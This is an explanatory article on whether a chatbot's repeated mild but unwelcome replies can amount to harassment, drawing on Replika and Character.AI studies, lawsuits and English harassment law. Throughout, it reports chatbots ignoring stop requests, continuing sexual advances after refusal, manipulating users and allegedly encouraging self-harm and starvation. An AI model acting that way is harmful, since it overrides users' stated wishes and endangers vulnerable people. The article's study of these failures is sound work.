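# When a chatbot's mild but repeated replies amount to harassment of a user

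## What harassment is, and how a chatbot comes to repeat itself

Harassment is unwanted conduct toward a person that persists and causes alarm or distress. Lawyers and clinicians developed the idea with human harassers in mind, such as neighbours, colleagues and former partners. Chatbots now talk to the same person day after day, and some keep doing things the person has asked them not to do.

In a hypothetical case, a woman tells the chatbot she talks to every evening to stop commenting on her weight. Over the next three weeks, it makes thirty more polite remarks about it. For example, it recommends the lighter of two lunches, says a photo makes her look slimmer, and asks how things are going with the scale. Each remark is a mild reply, meaning that a reasonable reader who saw it alone would not call it abusive or dangerous. Each is also an unwelcome reply, because she had already made a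 stop request by telling the chatbot not to comment on her weight.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes a case close to harassment. In 2023, the operator of an eating-disorder support chatbot suspended it after users reported that it repeatedly advised them to lose weight, restrict calories and weigh themselves often. That chatbot followed fixed rules and did not generate its own text, so the case shows how such advice can accumulate for a user but offers little evidence of how a modern chatbot comes to repeat it.

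### Insult and harassment

Three features ordinarily distinguish harassment from an insult, which can be over in a second: continuity (the conduct goes on or keeps coming back), distress in the person who receives it, and threat (something in the conduct makes the person afraid of what may follow). In the weight example, the continuity is clear, distress is likely but would have to be shown, and there seems to be no threat.

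That gap does not rule out harassment, since legal tests do not all require the three together. England's Protection from Harassment Act 1997, for example, requires conduct on at least two occasions but not a threat, and some legal systems will, in extreme cases, treat a single grave incident as harassment. But continuity alone does not make conduct harassment, since nobody calls it harassment when a phone reminds its owner every night to charge it.

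Repeated remarks from a person usually point to a motive. If a man brings up a colleague's weight thirty times after she has asked him to stop, most people will conclude that he has something against her, or at least doesn't care what she wants. That inference fails with a chatbot, which repeats itself for more mundane reasons.

### Companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants

Those causes vary somewhat with the product. Companies sell companion chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. One prominent example, Replika, had more than ten million registered users by October 2024. People use general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for many tasks, from drafting letters to fixing code.

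Most of the evidence on unwelcome persistence comes from companion chatbots. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) analysed 800 app-store reviews that they had classed as complaints of sexual harassment by Replika. Of these, 177 described advances that continued, often after the user had said "no" or "stop". The sample includes only people who chose to post a complaint, so the figure cannot be used to estimate how common the experience is. The researchers selected reviews using a definition of online sexual harassment they drew from earlier surveys and literature, so the users themselves may not have called it harassment.

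*A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) is the best source for a direct comparison of the two kinds of product. It compares the code of four companion systems with that of four assistants. Both groups had much the same machinery: memory that lasts between sessions, timers that start the model while the user is away, and rules for sending a message first. The assistants mostly used it to keep track of tasks, while the companions used it to maintain a relationship. The researchers read the code without running it, and all of it was open source, so their findings concern design and may not apply to commercial products like Replika.

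The distinction between companion chatbots and general-purpose ones is also less clear in use. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten people who had built their own companions on general-purpose models, and nine described theirs as a romantic partner. The woman in the example could be using either kind.

### How a chatbot persists without a grudge

A language model, the part of a chatbot that writes the replies, carries nothing over from one reply to the next. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, the application resends the earlier messages with each new one. Everything the model receives for a reply is its context window, which, as Anthropic's *Context windows* explains, includes the chatbot's own past replies. When a chatbot makes its twentieth remark about weight in one long chat, the model's input already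 contains the previous nineteen, which act as samples of how this chatbot talks to this user.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used a Claude model to sort 150 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The model classified about 14% of the turns as contaminated by earlier replies. The most common form was "intent override", in which a chatbot keeps to the content or style of an earlier answer even though the user has tried to correct it. The sample is small, a model did the sorting, and the published examples concern things like code settings and story locations. Still, intent override is a fair description of what the woman is getting.

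A new session starts with an empty conversation, so anything carried over from earlier chats comes from memory. The chatbot writes a note during one chat, and the application inserts it before the user's first message in the next, as Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains step by step. Whether the chatbot repeats itself depends largely on what the note includes. It may record on Tuesday that the user "wants to lose weight before the wedding" but leave out the user's request on Thursday to stop.

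Among the systems that Feng and colleagues compared, the assistant GAIA treats only the user's own statements as evidence. The companion Miru also stores impressions that the model forms from the dialogue, so it could come to treat a guess such as "insecure about her body" as fact, even if the user never confirmed it. The memory component Ombre Brain lets records fade unless they are important, emotionally intense or frequently recalled. Under such a rule, a painful subject that keeps coming up would be among the last to fade.

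Some users of companion chatbots have experienced this. One person interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) had asked for something iced on a hot day, and the chatbot's next reply repeated an old reminder to avoid cold things. The same person described a companion that kept returning to a painful experience despite attempts to move on. The paper's findings on memory come from eight interviews, which can show that the problem exists but not how often it occurs. Researchers have also built tests for the same problem in assistants with memory. *OP-Bench* (2026) checks for personal facts in answers that don't call for them, and *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) checks for facts that are stale, repetitive or explicitly removed by the user.

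The company can also introduce the subject from the start through the system prompt. This is a hidden instruction, commonly written by developers, that sets the chatbot's persona and goes to the model with every request. Suppose it describes a warm friend who looks after the user's health and encourages good habits. That description makes remarks about weight more likely on the first day and on the twenty-first, even though it never mentions weight. Real prompts can also specify how to interpret a user's behaviour. Miru's prompt instructs the model that silence may signal restraint and that a long absence may signal coldness.

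Some repetition starts earlier, in training. If developers train a model to keep people talking longer or to earn higher ratings, the kinds of replies that do so become more frequent for everyone. Namvarpour and colleagues report that Eugenia Kuyda, the head of Replika's maker, said that by August 2021 the app ran on an in-house model tuned on user feedback. Such feedback combines many people's tastes, so flirting that some users rewarded could reach others who had asked for a friend.

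*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) suggests what a measure of engagement might detect. After either side sent a message of romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average as it did after other messages. This is a correlation, and people absorbed in a romance may talk longer anyway. The finding also isn't evidence that any company trained on such a signal. Remarks about a user's weight might well make her leave, so rewards for engagement are the most speculative explanation for the example among the causes discussed here.

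Some products message users without being prompted. Dylan-heartbeat, a companion add-on in the comparison by Feng and colleagues, runs the model after a set period of silence and sends its output to the user's phone unless the model returns an explicit marker for staying silent. Miru sends a light greeting after a long silence or when a message goes unanswered. The assistants needed a more practical reason to act, and GAIA does so unprompted only for explicit reminders and tracked tasks. A user who closes the app to get away from the remarks could therefore still receive them from dylan-heartbeat or Miru, but GAIA would send only messages related to those reminders and tasks.

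### Why a stop request can fail

A model receives a user's request to stop as ordinary text, which can be lost. Some chat applications drop the oldest messages once the context window (the text a model can read at once) is full. Others replace the conversation with a summary, which Anthropic warns may lose details. Recent Claude models can read up to a million tokens (word fragments), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, so three weeks of chat in a single thread would probably fit. The request is more likely to be lost between sessions, if it wasn't saved, or in an application with a much shorter window.

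A chatbot may stop following a request even while the request remains in its context window. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a single instruction at the start of simulated conversations and checked all fifty replies against it. Average compliance fell by 26% from the first reply to the last. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost no more than about 12%. When the researchers replaced the instruction with a new one, compliance returned to its starting level and then often fell faster than before. If requests to stop follow the same pattern, a user who repeats hers would see the remarks stop for a while and then return, which may feel worse than if her request had no effect at all. But the researchers tested instructions about style and format and excluded those about content, so the 26% figure does not apply to requests to avoid a topic.

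*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier studies with similar findings. In one, models followed their instructions noticeably less closely within eight rounds of conversation. In another, models gradually lost track of limits that users had set and went back to their default patterns. One hypothesis is that the growing conversation comes to influence the replies more than the original instruction does. If so, the hidden persona should fade along with the stop request, and the replies would depend mainly on the conversation itself, which by now is full of comments about her weight.

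Another difficulty is that a model may say what it has been told to leave out. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked a small open model 2,500 questions and forbade it to give the expected one-word answer. The model broke the ban in 5% of samples when it had been unlikely to give that word anyway, and in 44% when the word was the obvious answer. In about a quarter of the failures, the ban had made the word more likely. One-word answers from one small model are very different from a chat about lunch, but the result suggests that a ban on discussing weight would be hardest to keep when food or clothes come up.

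Persisting after a user says no is sometimes deliberate, and even defensible. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) covers 2,550 test conversations with 17 chatbots, including the models behind well-known general-purpose assistants. Each conversation opened with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, and the tester refused every time the chatbot recommended outside help. Some chatbots dropped the recommendation almost at once and others kept it up through repeated refusals, with leading companies' flagship models at both ends of the range. Whether a chatbot persists therefore depends partly on how a company builds its model, and continuing to name a crisis line is very different from what the chatbot in the weight example does.

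Whether a chatbot keeps respecting a refusal also depends on how the developer handles it. In the companion N.E.K.O, program code makes the next invitation to a game wait longer after the user declines one. GAIA's prompt asks the model not to repeat offers that the user has turned down, which works only as long as the model complies. Miru saves the user's responses to its messages in its record of the relationship, but Feng and colleagues found no code that shows those responses to the model. Guo and colleagues point out that a prompt leaves the barred material where the model can see it, and that enforcing the exclusion would require a separate step to remove the material before the model writes anything.

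### The two questions

Companies can screen replies with a per-message filter, a classifier that scores each message separately and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Such a filter gives each of thirty mild replies a low score. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) makes the general point that one affectionate or flattering message may be benign, but repeated ones may not be.

Can replies that are individually mild but consistently unwelcome meet the tests for harassment? If so, would a filter that checks each reply separately ever detect the harassment?

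## Reading a chat history: which replies to count

Thirty polite remarks about a woman's weight can add up to harassment only if there were in fact thirty and they belong together. Someone has to read the chat history and decide which replies to count. Two careful readers can easily reach different totals if, for example, only one of them counts a calorie figure she asked for or a line from a game.

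Social scientists handle this problem by coding, which means they settle a list of questions in advance, answer every question for every item, and keep the answers so that others can check them. Six questions cover most of what people will need to know about a chatbot's replies to apply a legal or clinical test.

The reader needs both sides of the conversation, with dates. Votes, settings, saved memory notes and the persona's description also help, because they can show a refusal that never appears in the text or explain why a subject came back. It is best to name the conduct before starting. In the running example, the conduct is remarks about the woman's weight or diet. A reader who widens the subject along the way, from weight to clothes to nagging in general, can find a pattern in almost any long chat.

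### Six questions about each reply

The reader first asks whether the reply was directed at the user. A remark that a singer has put on weight may be unpleasant, but it concerns somebody else. Research on harmful chatbot output often groups remarks about the user with remarks about other people. For example, *My Replika Cheated on Me and She Liked It* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines verbal abuse by Replika to include insults to either.

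It also matters who raised the subject. Zhang and colleagues define four roles for a chatbot, based on who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot takes part. A perpetrator starts the behaviour and carries it out, for example by insulting the user. An instigator starts it but leaves the acting to the user, for example by suggesting drugs. If the user starts it, a chatbot that joins in or helps is a facilitator, and one that approves or merely fails to object is an enabler. Harassment is something done to a person, so it fits the perpetrator best. But raising a subject does not license every reply to it, so a user who says she feels fat has not asked for an insult about her weight.

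Whether a reply was unwelcome is harder to judge, because people refuse in several ways. Namvarpour and colleagues analysed reviews by Replika users, some of whom had typed refusals, downvoted messages, mentioned that they had a partner, or set the app to act as a friend or a brother. A typed refusal or a setting is strong evidence. Mentioning a partner is weaker evidence, since people in relationships sometimes flirt with chatbots, and silence is very weak evidence either way. It helps to record the sign behind each judgement.

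A stop request deserves its own entry, even though a reply that ignores one is nearly always unwelcome as well, because the request shows the date from which the user had explicitly refused. The reader also has to decide what the request covered and whether the user later withdrew it. If a user asks the chatbot to stop commenting on her weight, her request surely covers a question about the bathroom scale, but it covers a recommendation of soup only if the chatbot gave her figure as the reason.

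Role-play needs a separate question because a line from a game can look like abuse in a chat history. Namvarpour and colleagues borrow from feminist writers the view that consent must be voluntary, informed, specific, unburdensome and open to withdrawal. Two of these conditions matter most here. Because consent is specific, agreeing to a scene does not mean agreeing to everything the chatbot might put in it. Some reviewers who had paid for Replika's romantic-partner setting still complained that it acted out assaults on them. And because a user can withdraw consent, the exception for role-play ends when she ends the scene.

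Finally, a reply may be linked to earlier ones by the same chat, saved memory or persona, or only by the company behind them. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against Character.AI, a platform where people talk to AI characters, describes each reply as a prediction of what the character would write next, given its "definition" and the chat history. Replies from one character in one chat therefore share a definition and chat history, while replies from two characters on the platform may share only the underlying model.

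### Ten replies, coded

The constructed history in the table is a shortened version of the woman's. It has ten replies from a companion chatbot app, all touching on weight or diet. She gave the second a thumbs-down. On Tuesday morning, before the third, she asked the chatbot to stop commenting on her weight.

| Reply | What the chatbot wrote | Directed at her | Who raised it | Unwelcome | After the stop request | Role-play she asked for | Link to earlier replies |
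|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Mon | Suggested soup over pasta, for her figure | Yes | Chatbot | No sign | No | No | None yet |
| 2, Mon | Remarked that a photo made her look slimmer | Yes | Chatbot | Yes | No | No | Same chat |
| 3, Tue | Apologised and promised not to mention her weight | Yes | User | No | Yes | No | Same chat |
| 4, Tue | Recommended the lighter of two dinners, for her figure | Yes | Chatbot | Yes | Yes | No | Same chat |
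| 5, Wed | Gave the calories in a bagel, which she had asked for | Yes | User | No | Yes | No | Same chat |
| 6, Wed | Remarked that a singer had put on weight | No | Chatbot | No sign | Yes | No | Same chat |
| 7, Thu | As a boxing coach in a scene she had set up, told her character she was over the limit | Her character only | User | No | Yes | Yes | Same chat |
| 8, Thu | After she had ended the scene, asked in the coach's voice whether she had weighed herself | Yes | Chatbot | Yes | Yes | No | Same chat |
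| 9, Fri | As a different persona with no shared memory, suggested a diet | Yes | Chatbot | Yes | Yes | No | Same company only |
| 10, Sat | As the first persona in a new chat, asked how things were going with the scale | Yes | Chatbot | Yes | Yes | No | Saved memory note |

There are ten mentions in total. Eight were directed at her, and six of those were on subjects she had not raised. Five of the six were unwelcome, four of those came after the stop request, and three of those came from the same chat or from a note saved by the same persona. The role-play question leaves the count at three, because an earlier step already excluded reply 7.

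Of the eight replies on the subject after the stop request, only four were unwelcome. The others were the apology, the calorie count, the singer and the boxing scene. Counting all eight would be easier, but a company defending itself could point to the four harmless ones to make the whole list look silly.

Some entries are debatable. If a reader thinks the boxing game was still going on at reply 8, the strictest count falls from three to two. Someone could also argue that she withdrew her request on Wednesday by asking about the bagel, in which case only reply 4 followed a request that still stood, and the count would be one. This argument seems weak, since asking for a fact about food does not invite comments on her body, but a reader should record that the total depends on rejecting it. Whether reply 9 counts depends on whether the series belongs to one persona or to the company that runs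 all the personas. That is partly a legal question, so it is safest to record the kind of link and give both totals.

The count also depends on how much of the history survives. If the woman kept only Saturday's chat, the record would contain a friendly question about a scale and no refusal.

Since so much rests on judgement, a second person should code the history without seeing the first reader's answers. Researchers often measure the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that chance alone would produce:

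κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two readers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The first reader marked five of the ten replies as unwelcome. Suppose the second marks the same five and also the remark about the singer, taking it as a hint. They agree on nine replies and would agree on five by chance, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement.

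In a study by Namvarpour and colleagues, two people agreed almost perfectly on whether reviews concerned sexual harassment (kappa = 0.994). On finer codes, such as whether a review described persistence, kappa still ranged from 0.64 to 1.0 after three rounds of practice. People reading a chat history will probably also agree more easily on what a reply was about than on whether it was unwelcome.

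### Complaints give the pattern without the messages

Conversations with companion chatbots are private, so researchers have often had to rely on what users choose to publish. App-store complaints can describe a pattern, because the writer is looking back over the whole experience. This makes the Replika review study useful, but its figures depend heavily on how the team selected the reviews.

Namvarpour and colleagues began with 154,315 English-language reviews from the US version of the Google Play Store, dated September 2017 to October 2023. They removed 51,730 that had fewer than six tokens or more than 68, the short ones for lack of context and the long ones to save money. A sentiment classifier then kept the 35,105 with a negative tone. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, searched these for complaints of sexual harassment and flagged 1,040. Two people checked all of these by hand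 and threw out 240, or 23%, as false positives, which left 800.

The 800 reviews probably belong in the sample, since annotators checked them by hand. But the annotators did not check the roughly 34,000 negative reviews that the model had not flagged, apart from any in a trial sample of 500, so the hand check did not recover complaints that the model missed. The length limit may be a bigger problem for studying persistence, because the study excluded the longest reviews, and a user would need some space to describe what a chatbot did over several weeks.

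The definition also matters. The researchers counted any unwelcome sexual behaviour that made a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated, and one message could be enough. So the 800 are not 800 reports of a repeated pattern. The team sorted them by what the user complained of:

| What the review described | Reviews (of 800) |
|---|---|
| Persistent misbehaviour | 177 |
| Unwanted sending of, or requests for, photos | 106 |
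| Advances that led to a subscription offer | 93 |
| Failed safety controls | 85 |
| Advances very early in the relationship | 79 |
| Role-play that made the user uncomfortable | 23 |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 |

One review could receive several codes, which is why the column adds up to 880. Adding the 177 to the 85 therefore doesn't give a number of users, because some people surely complained both that the advances continued and that the controls didn't stop them.

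The 85 reviews about failed controls are the most relevant to unwelcome replies, since these users had refused in ways the app provided. Some had repeatedly downvoted the advances, and others had typed commands that were supposed to stop the conversation. One had chosen the brother setting so that Replika would not flirt, and reported that it flirted anyway. In terms of the six questions, that review describes advances directed at a user who had already refused them. It omits how many there were, how long they went on and what the messages said.

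The missing wording is a serious gap for a question about mild replies. Some of the reported advances were plainly not mild, such as a reply about being tied up, sent to a user who had mentioned being in a relationship. Other users complained of flirting, which might have looked harmless in any single message. The study is good evidence that a companion chatbot can persist after refusal, but it cannot show how often the persistent messages were mild.

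The 800 complaints make up about 0.5% of the reviews collected and 2.3% of the negative ones, and the 177 make up 22% of the complaints. Calculating a rate among users would require knowing how many people used the app and how many of them received such messages, and the reviews don't include either number. These shares could overstate the rate because unhappy users may be more likely to post, as the researchers point out, or understate it because other users will have deleted the app without telling anyone.

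Changes over time are somewhat more informative. Harassment complaints peaked in December 2022, at 2.97% of that month's reviews. (The paper's text gives the year as 2023, but its timeline of events shows that this is an error.) Replika's avatars had started sending selfies around September 2022, and in December the company extended erotic selfies to male avatars. Complaints fell sharply after the company restricted erotic role-play in early 2023. The peak came just before the press covered the story, so publicity is unlikely to have caused it. The timing suggests that product decisions caused at least some of the behaviour, although other changes to the app in the same months could have contributed.

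### Screenshots give the messages without the history

Screenshots preserve what the chatbot wrote, but usually only a few turns of it. Zhang and colleagues collected images posted between March 2017 and March 2023 to r/replika, the largest Reddit forum for Replika users. Software extracted the text and identified each speaker by the text's position on the screen, yielding 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users. Two researchers coded 2,000 of the excerpts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, coded the rest after its agreement with the human labels reached a kappa of 0.66.

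The study found harmful behaviour in 10,314 excerpts, or about 29%. This is a share of the conversations that people thought worth posting, so it isn't a rate for Replika's conversations in general. The harmful excerpts fell into six categories:

| Category | Excerpts | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 3,539 | Sexual misconduct (1,678), antisocial behaviour (1,036), physical aggression (825) |
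| Relational transgression | 2,676 | Disregard (1,358), control (639), manipulation (365), infidelity (314) |
| Misinformation | 1,931 | False claims about the world or about the chatbot itself |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 972 | Verbal abuse (658), biased opinions (314) |
| Self-inflicted harm | 772 | Substance abuse (468), self-harm and suicide (304) |
| Privacy violations | 424 | Spying on the user, or hinting at it |

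Much of the largest category isn't harassment, although the word is in its name. The category includes a proposal to rob a bank for fun, and scenes in which users gave Replika a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do. The user started the violence in those scenes, and it often wasn't aimed at the user, so the first two questions of the coding scheme would exclude most of those scenes.

Sexual misconduct comes much closer. Zhang and colleagues define it mainly as unwanted sexual remarks or advances, and they look for users who expressed discomfort, refused, or asked the chatbot to stop. In one example, the user wrote "stop", Replika asked whether it should stop, and the user had to repeat the request. But the definition also includes sexual conversations with underage users and remarks that make light of unethical sexual practices, whether or not anyone objected. The 1,678 excerpts therefore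 cannot all be counted as ignored refusals.

Relational transgression attracts less attention, but it may be the more interesting category for mild replies. When a user mentioned that her daughter had been bullied, Replika answered that it was Monday and time to get back to work. When another asked whether to leave work early, Replika said yes, because it would give them more time together. A reasonable reader might call the first reply clumsy and the second a bit clingy. If either kind of reply continued for weeks after the user had objected, the same reader might call it harassment.

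The excerpts can't show whether that happened. Each has a single label for its main harmful behaviour, so three unwelcome advances in one screenshot count the same as one. The published counts also don't connect excerpts from the same person, although the average user in the dataset contributed between three and four. People are probably also more inclined to post a startling reply than the thirtieth dull one. A screenshot collection is useful for finding out what a chatbot can write at its worst, but it will tend to miss mild replies that add up over time.

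The four roles are similarly limited because Zhang and colleagues illustrate them with examples but do not count how many excerpts belong to each. Readers therefore cannot learn from the study how often Replika, rather than the user, started the trouble. A short excerpt could also mislead readers about who started it, since the user may have raised the subject ten messages before the screenshot begins.

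Both datasets describe an older Replika. The company brought back erotic role-play for selected users about a month after shutting it down in early 2023, but the screenshots end in March of that year and the reviews in October. Namvarpour and colleagues found Facebook adverts from the summer of 2024 that promoted flirting, role-play and provocative selfies, so the company was evidently still marketing Replika for romance then. The adverts don't show how it responded to a user who had refused.

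### Single shocking messages and repeated mild ones

The clearest recent examples of cruelty by a companion chatbot come from a lawsuit Kentucky's attorney general filed in January 2026 against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, and its two founders. The public complaint had most of the example conversations blacked out. On October 7, 2026, the state filed an unredacted version, whose contents Horwitz (2026) reported in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*.

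According to the state, the conversations took place in 2025. One chatbot allegedly called a user who felt down about their appearance "ugly as hell" and "a whale", and recommended not eating for a week or more. Another allegedly encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. In March 2025 a user wrote to the company's help centre that a chatbot had become aggressive, mocked them as a mentally ill child and told them to throw themselves off a bridge. The filing alleges that at least some of the users were children.

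These are allegations, and Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear. Character.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, but has previously said that it prioritises users' safety. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to get similar replies from the platform and could not. This is weak evidence about the alleged conversations, because the company has added safeguards since then and one tester can try only a few of its characters.

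The published facts are not enough to code the "whale" message fully. It was directed at the user, who had apparently raised the subject of their appearance. It is hard to imagine anyone wanting that answer, but role-play cannot be ruled out. Character.AI lets users create characters by writing a description and some sample dialogue, so a user could have written a bully. Nothing reported so far shows whether the user had asked the chatbot to stop or whether it had written anything similar before.

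The help-centre email gives a little more evidence. A user who reports a message to the company has made it fairly clear that the message was unwelcome, and the word "become" suggests that the chatbot's tone changed over time. But reporting a message to the company is different from asking the chatbot to stop, and two quoted lines are not enough to establish a series.

None of these messages could reasonably be called mild. Each might be serious enough to matter by itself, and a person could recognise the problem without reading the rest of the conversation. They are therefore weak evidence about polite remarks that become oppressive through repetition. A reader who finds both kinds in one history should list them separately. If the woman's chatbot had called her a whale once among thirty polite comments, reporting a total of thirty-one remarks would hide the insult, while quoting only the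 insult would leave out the three weeks of polite comments.

The complaint also draws on private lawsuits that allege long-running relationships with chatbots. One concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide. His mother alleged that a chatbot had encouraged him to engage only with it, and the complaint cites a journal entry in which he wrote that he couldn't go a day without it. Character.AI and Google settled that case in January 2026. The alleged messages would score high on several of the six questions, since they were directed at him, came from the same character and continued over time. But the complaint does not describe a refusal. Messages that isolate a user may do terrible harm even if he welcomes them, but they should not be recorded as unwelcome. A harassment case would have to explain why Setzer's attachment did not count as acceptance, and the obvious first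 argument would be his age.

A user can also choose a subject by choosing a character. The Kentucky Attorney General cites a journalist who opened an account with a stated age of 16 and talked to a "pro-anorexia" chatbot, which recommended severe calorie restriction and long daily exercise. The journalist had sought out that character, so the replies were dangerous but not unwelcome. The same advice would need a different entry if it came from a general-purpose assistant, or from the woman's companion after she had told it to stop.

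Another allegation resembles reply 9 in the constructed history, in which a second persona took up the subject. The complaint cites a television report about Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who also died by suicide, and describes extensive and often sexually explicit chats that between 10 and 20 different chatbots had initiated. A reader who counted each character's messages separately might find only a handful from each, even though the user received all the advances in one app. Recording the link as "same company only" lets the reader still calculate a combined total without assuming that it is the right one.

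Only the full chat histories could show whether the messages in the Kentucky filing were isolated or part of a longer series. Character Technologies holds a large volume of private conversations and was in bankruptcy proceedings by October 2026, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A coalition of 40 attorneys general has asked for privacy and safety protections in any sale of the business or its data.

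## The legal test: when a series of acts becomes harassment

A tally of unwelcome replies is evidence, but whether they amount to harassment depends on the legal test. These tests differ on how serious the acts must be, how much distress they must cause, and what the person responsible must have known or intended. For chatbots, the important questions are whether mild acts can together amount to harassment and whether the claim requires an intention that a machine does not have.

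English law is a good starting point because one statute covers almost every setting, and a company has already argued in an English court that the offending letters came from a computer. The English cases concern letters, telephone calls and quarrels at work, so applying them to a chatbot means reasoning by analogy.

### The English Act, element by element

The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 bans a "course of conduct" that amounts to harassment of another person, if the one responsible knows or ought to know that it does. A course of conduct is a series of connected acts that a court judges as a whole. Breaking the ban is a crime with a maximum sentence of six months in prison. The victim can also sue for damages, including for anxiety, or ask for an injunction, a court order to stop. The crime and the civil wrong have the same elements, but a prosecutor has to prove them to a higher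 standard.

Conduct toward one person must take place on at least two occasions, and speech counts as conduct. The occasions must also be connected. In *Pratt v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2001), the High Court accepted that two incidents can be enough, though the two in that case only just formed a course of conduct, and it told prosecutors to check for one. In *James v Crown Prosecution Service* (2009), the court added that incidents must be related in type and context, and that a case weakens as they become fewer and further apart. Thirty remarks from one chatbot about a woman's weight in three weeks should easily pass this part of the test, but one remark in March and another in October might not.

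Abuse can be a course of conduct even when the victim chose to approach the abuser. Mr James had telephoned social services to complain about his care, and on two of the days in question the manager he swore at was returning his call. He objected that the manager had chosen to contact him, and the court called this argument hopeless. But Lord Justice Elias added that the victim's choice might be relevant to whether the conduct is harassment. A company could therefore point out that the woman opened the app herself every evening. A court might give her choice more weight than the manager's, because the manager had a duty to ring back and nobody has a duty to open a companion app. It would help her case if she used the chatbot for other things that she valued.

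Under the Act, harassment includes alarming people or causing them distress, but the Act does not define it further. The High Court held in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Ramsdale* (2001) that either is enough. The remarks could therefore count as harassment even if they upset the woman without frightening her.

It is less clear whether the conduct must actually cause distress. In *Majrowski v Guy's and St Thomas's NHS Trust* (2006), a decision of the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, Baroness Hale wrote that conduct might be harassment even if it caused no alarm or distress. In the Supreme Court's *Hayes v Willoughby* (2013), Lord Sumption described harassment more narrowly, as conduct that is "calculated to and does cause" alarm, fear or distress. Neither appeal depended on this point. Thompsons' *Court of Appeal says harassment must be criminal*, a law firm's note on another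 case, describes the test as objective, so "calculated" refers to the effect the conduct was likely to have, not to a plan.

The mental element is fairly easy to prove. A claimant can show either that the defendant knew the conduct was harassment or that a reasonable person "in possession of the same information" would have thought so. Mr James did not have to know he was committing an offence. For a chatbot, the information would include the user's request to stop, assuming anyone at the company can be treated as having it. *Ferguson v British Gas*, discussed below, is the main case on that problem.

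Even then, the defendant has a defence if it can show that the conduct was reasonable in the circumstances, that a law required it, or that its purpose was to prevent or detect crime. A company would have a strong case that its chatbot acted reasonably if it kept naming a crisis line to a suicidal user who had declined help, but thirty comments on a healthy user's figure would be much harder to defend.

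A defence can also stop applying partway through a series of acts. Mr Willoughby spent years accusing his former employer, Mr Hayes, of fraud, and exchanged about 400 communications with the Official Receiver, a public insolvency official. At first he could rely on the crime-prevention defence. In June 2007 the Official Receiver reported that the evidence did not support him, but he carried on. The Supreme Court held that from then on his conduct was irrational and the defence no longer protected him. A similar argument could apply to a chatbot that encourages a user to diet at her request and continues after she changes her mind.

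The Act has a separate offence of putting people in fear of violence, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. The victim must fear on at least two occasions that violence will be used against them, and the defendant must know, or ought to know, that the conduct will cause that fear each time. The defence of reasonable conduct is also narrower, covering only conduct that protects a person or property. Repetition helps the prosecution less here, because many mildly unpleasant incidents cannot replace the two frightening ones. Remarks about lunch would fall far short of this test. Even a chatbot that acted out an attack would probably fall outside the offence, unless the user believed that real violence would follow.

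One of the Act's stalking offences carries the same maximum sentence, but a prosecutor can prove either fear of violence or serious alarm or distress that has substantially affected the victim's daily life. The Act's examples of stalking include contacting someone by any means, so the nearest equivalent would be a companion chatbot that kept messaging a user who had closed the app to get away from it.

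### Whether each act has to be harassing

Suppose a company's lawyer went through the chatbot's thirty remarks to the woman one at a time. Recommending soup, complimenting a photo, or asking about a bathroom scale isn't harassment. If a court could count only remarks that were harassment on their own, she would lose, however many there were.

In *Conn v Sunderland City Council* (2007), Lord Justice Gage wrote that a course of conduct needs at least two "incidents of harassment", which suggests that each act must amount to harassment by itself. According to Thompsons, the law firm that won the claimant's case at trial, a supervisor had threatened to punch out a cabin window and later threatened to give the claimant "a good hiding". The Court of Appeal reversed the result because the incidents were not serious enough.

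In *Iqbal v Dean Manson Solicitors* (2011), the court rejected the approach of judging each act on its own. Mr Iqbal, a solicitor, was acting against a small law firm that had once employed him, and the firm sent him three hostile letters. The first raised concerns about his integrity, the second accused him of a personal vendetta, and the third suggested that he had misled the Law Society and the public (Craven, 2011, *Case law, Iqbal v Dean Manson, harassment by letter*). He sued for harassment, and the firm applied to have the claim struck out, which means ended before trial, usually because it would fail even if the claimant proved every allegation.

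A High Court judge agreed with the firm. He thought the first two letters could not be oppressive or unreasonable, and that although the third arguably was, one harassing letter is not a course of conduct. The Court of Appeal reinstated the claim. Lord Justice Rix explained that the series of acts must amount to harassment, but the individual acts need not. He gave the example of a stalker who walks past someone's door, or telephones and hangs up without speaking. This may mean nothing if it happens once but be harassment if it keeps happening, and a court can only tell by looking at all the incidents together.

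This is very helpful to someone complaining of mild replies, because a silent telephone call is, if anything, milder than a comment about a person's weight. But *Iqbal* is weaker support than the quotation suggests. The court decided only that the claim could go ahead. It also thought each of the three letters was arguably harassing even when read alone, as 5RB, a set of media barristers, points out in its summary, *Iqbal v Dean Manson Solicitors*. The claim could therefore have gone ahead without the reasoning about the series.

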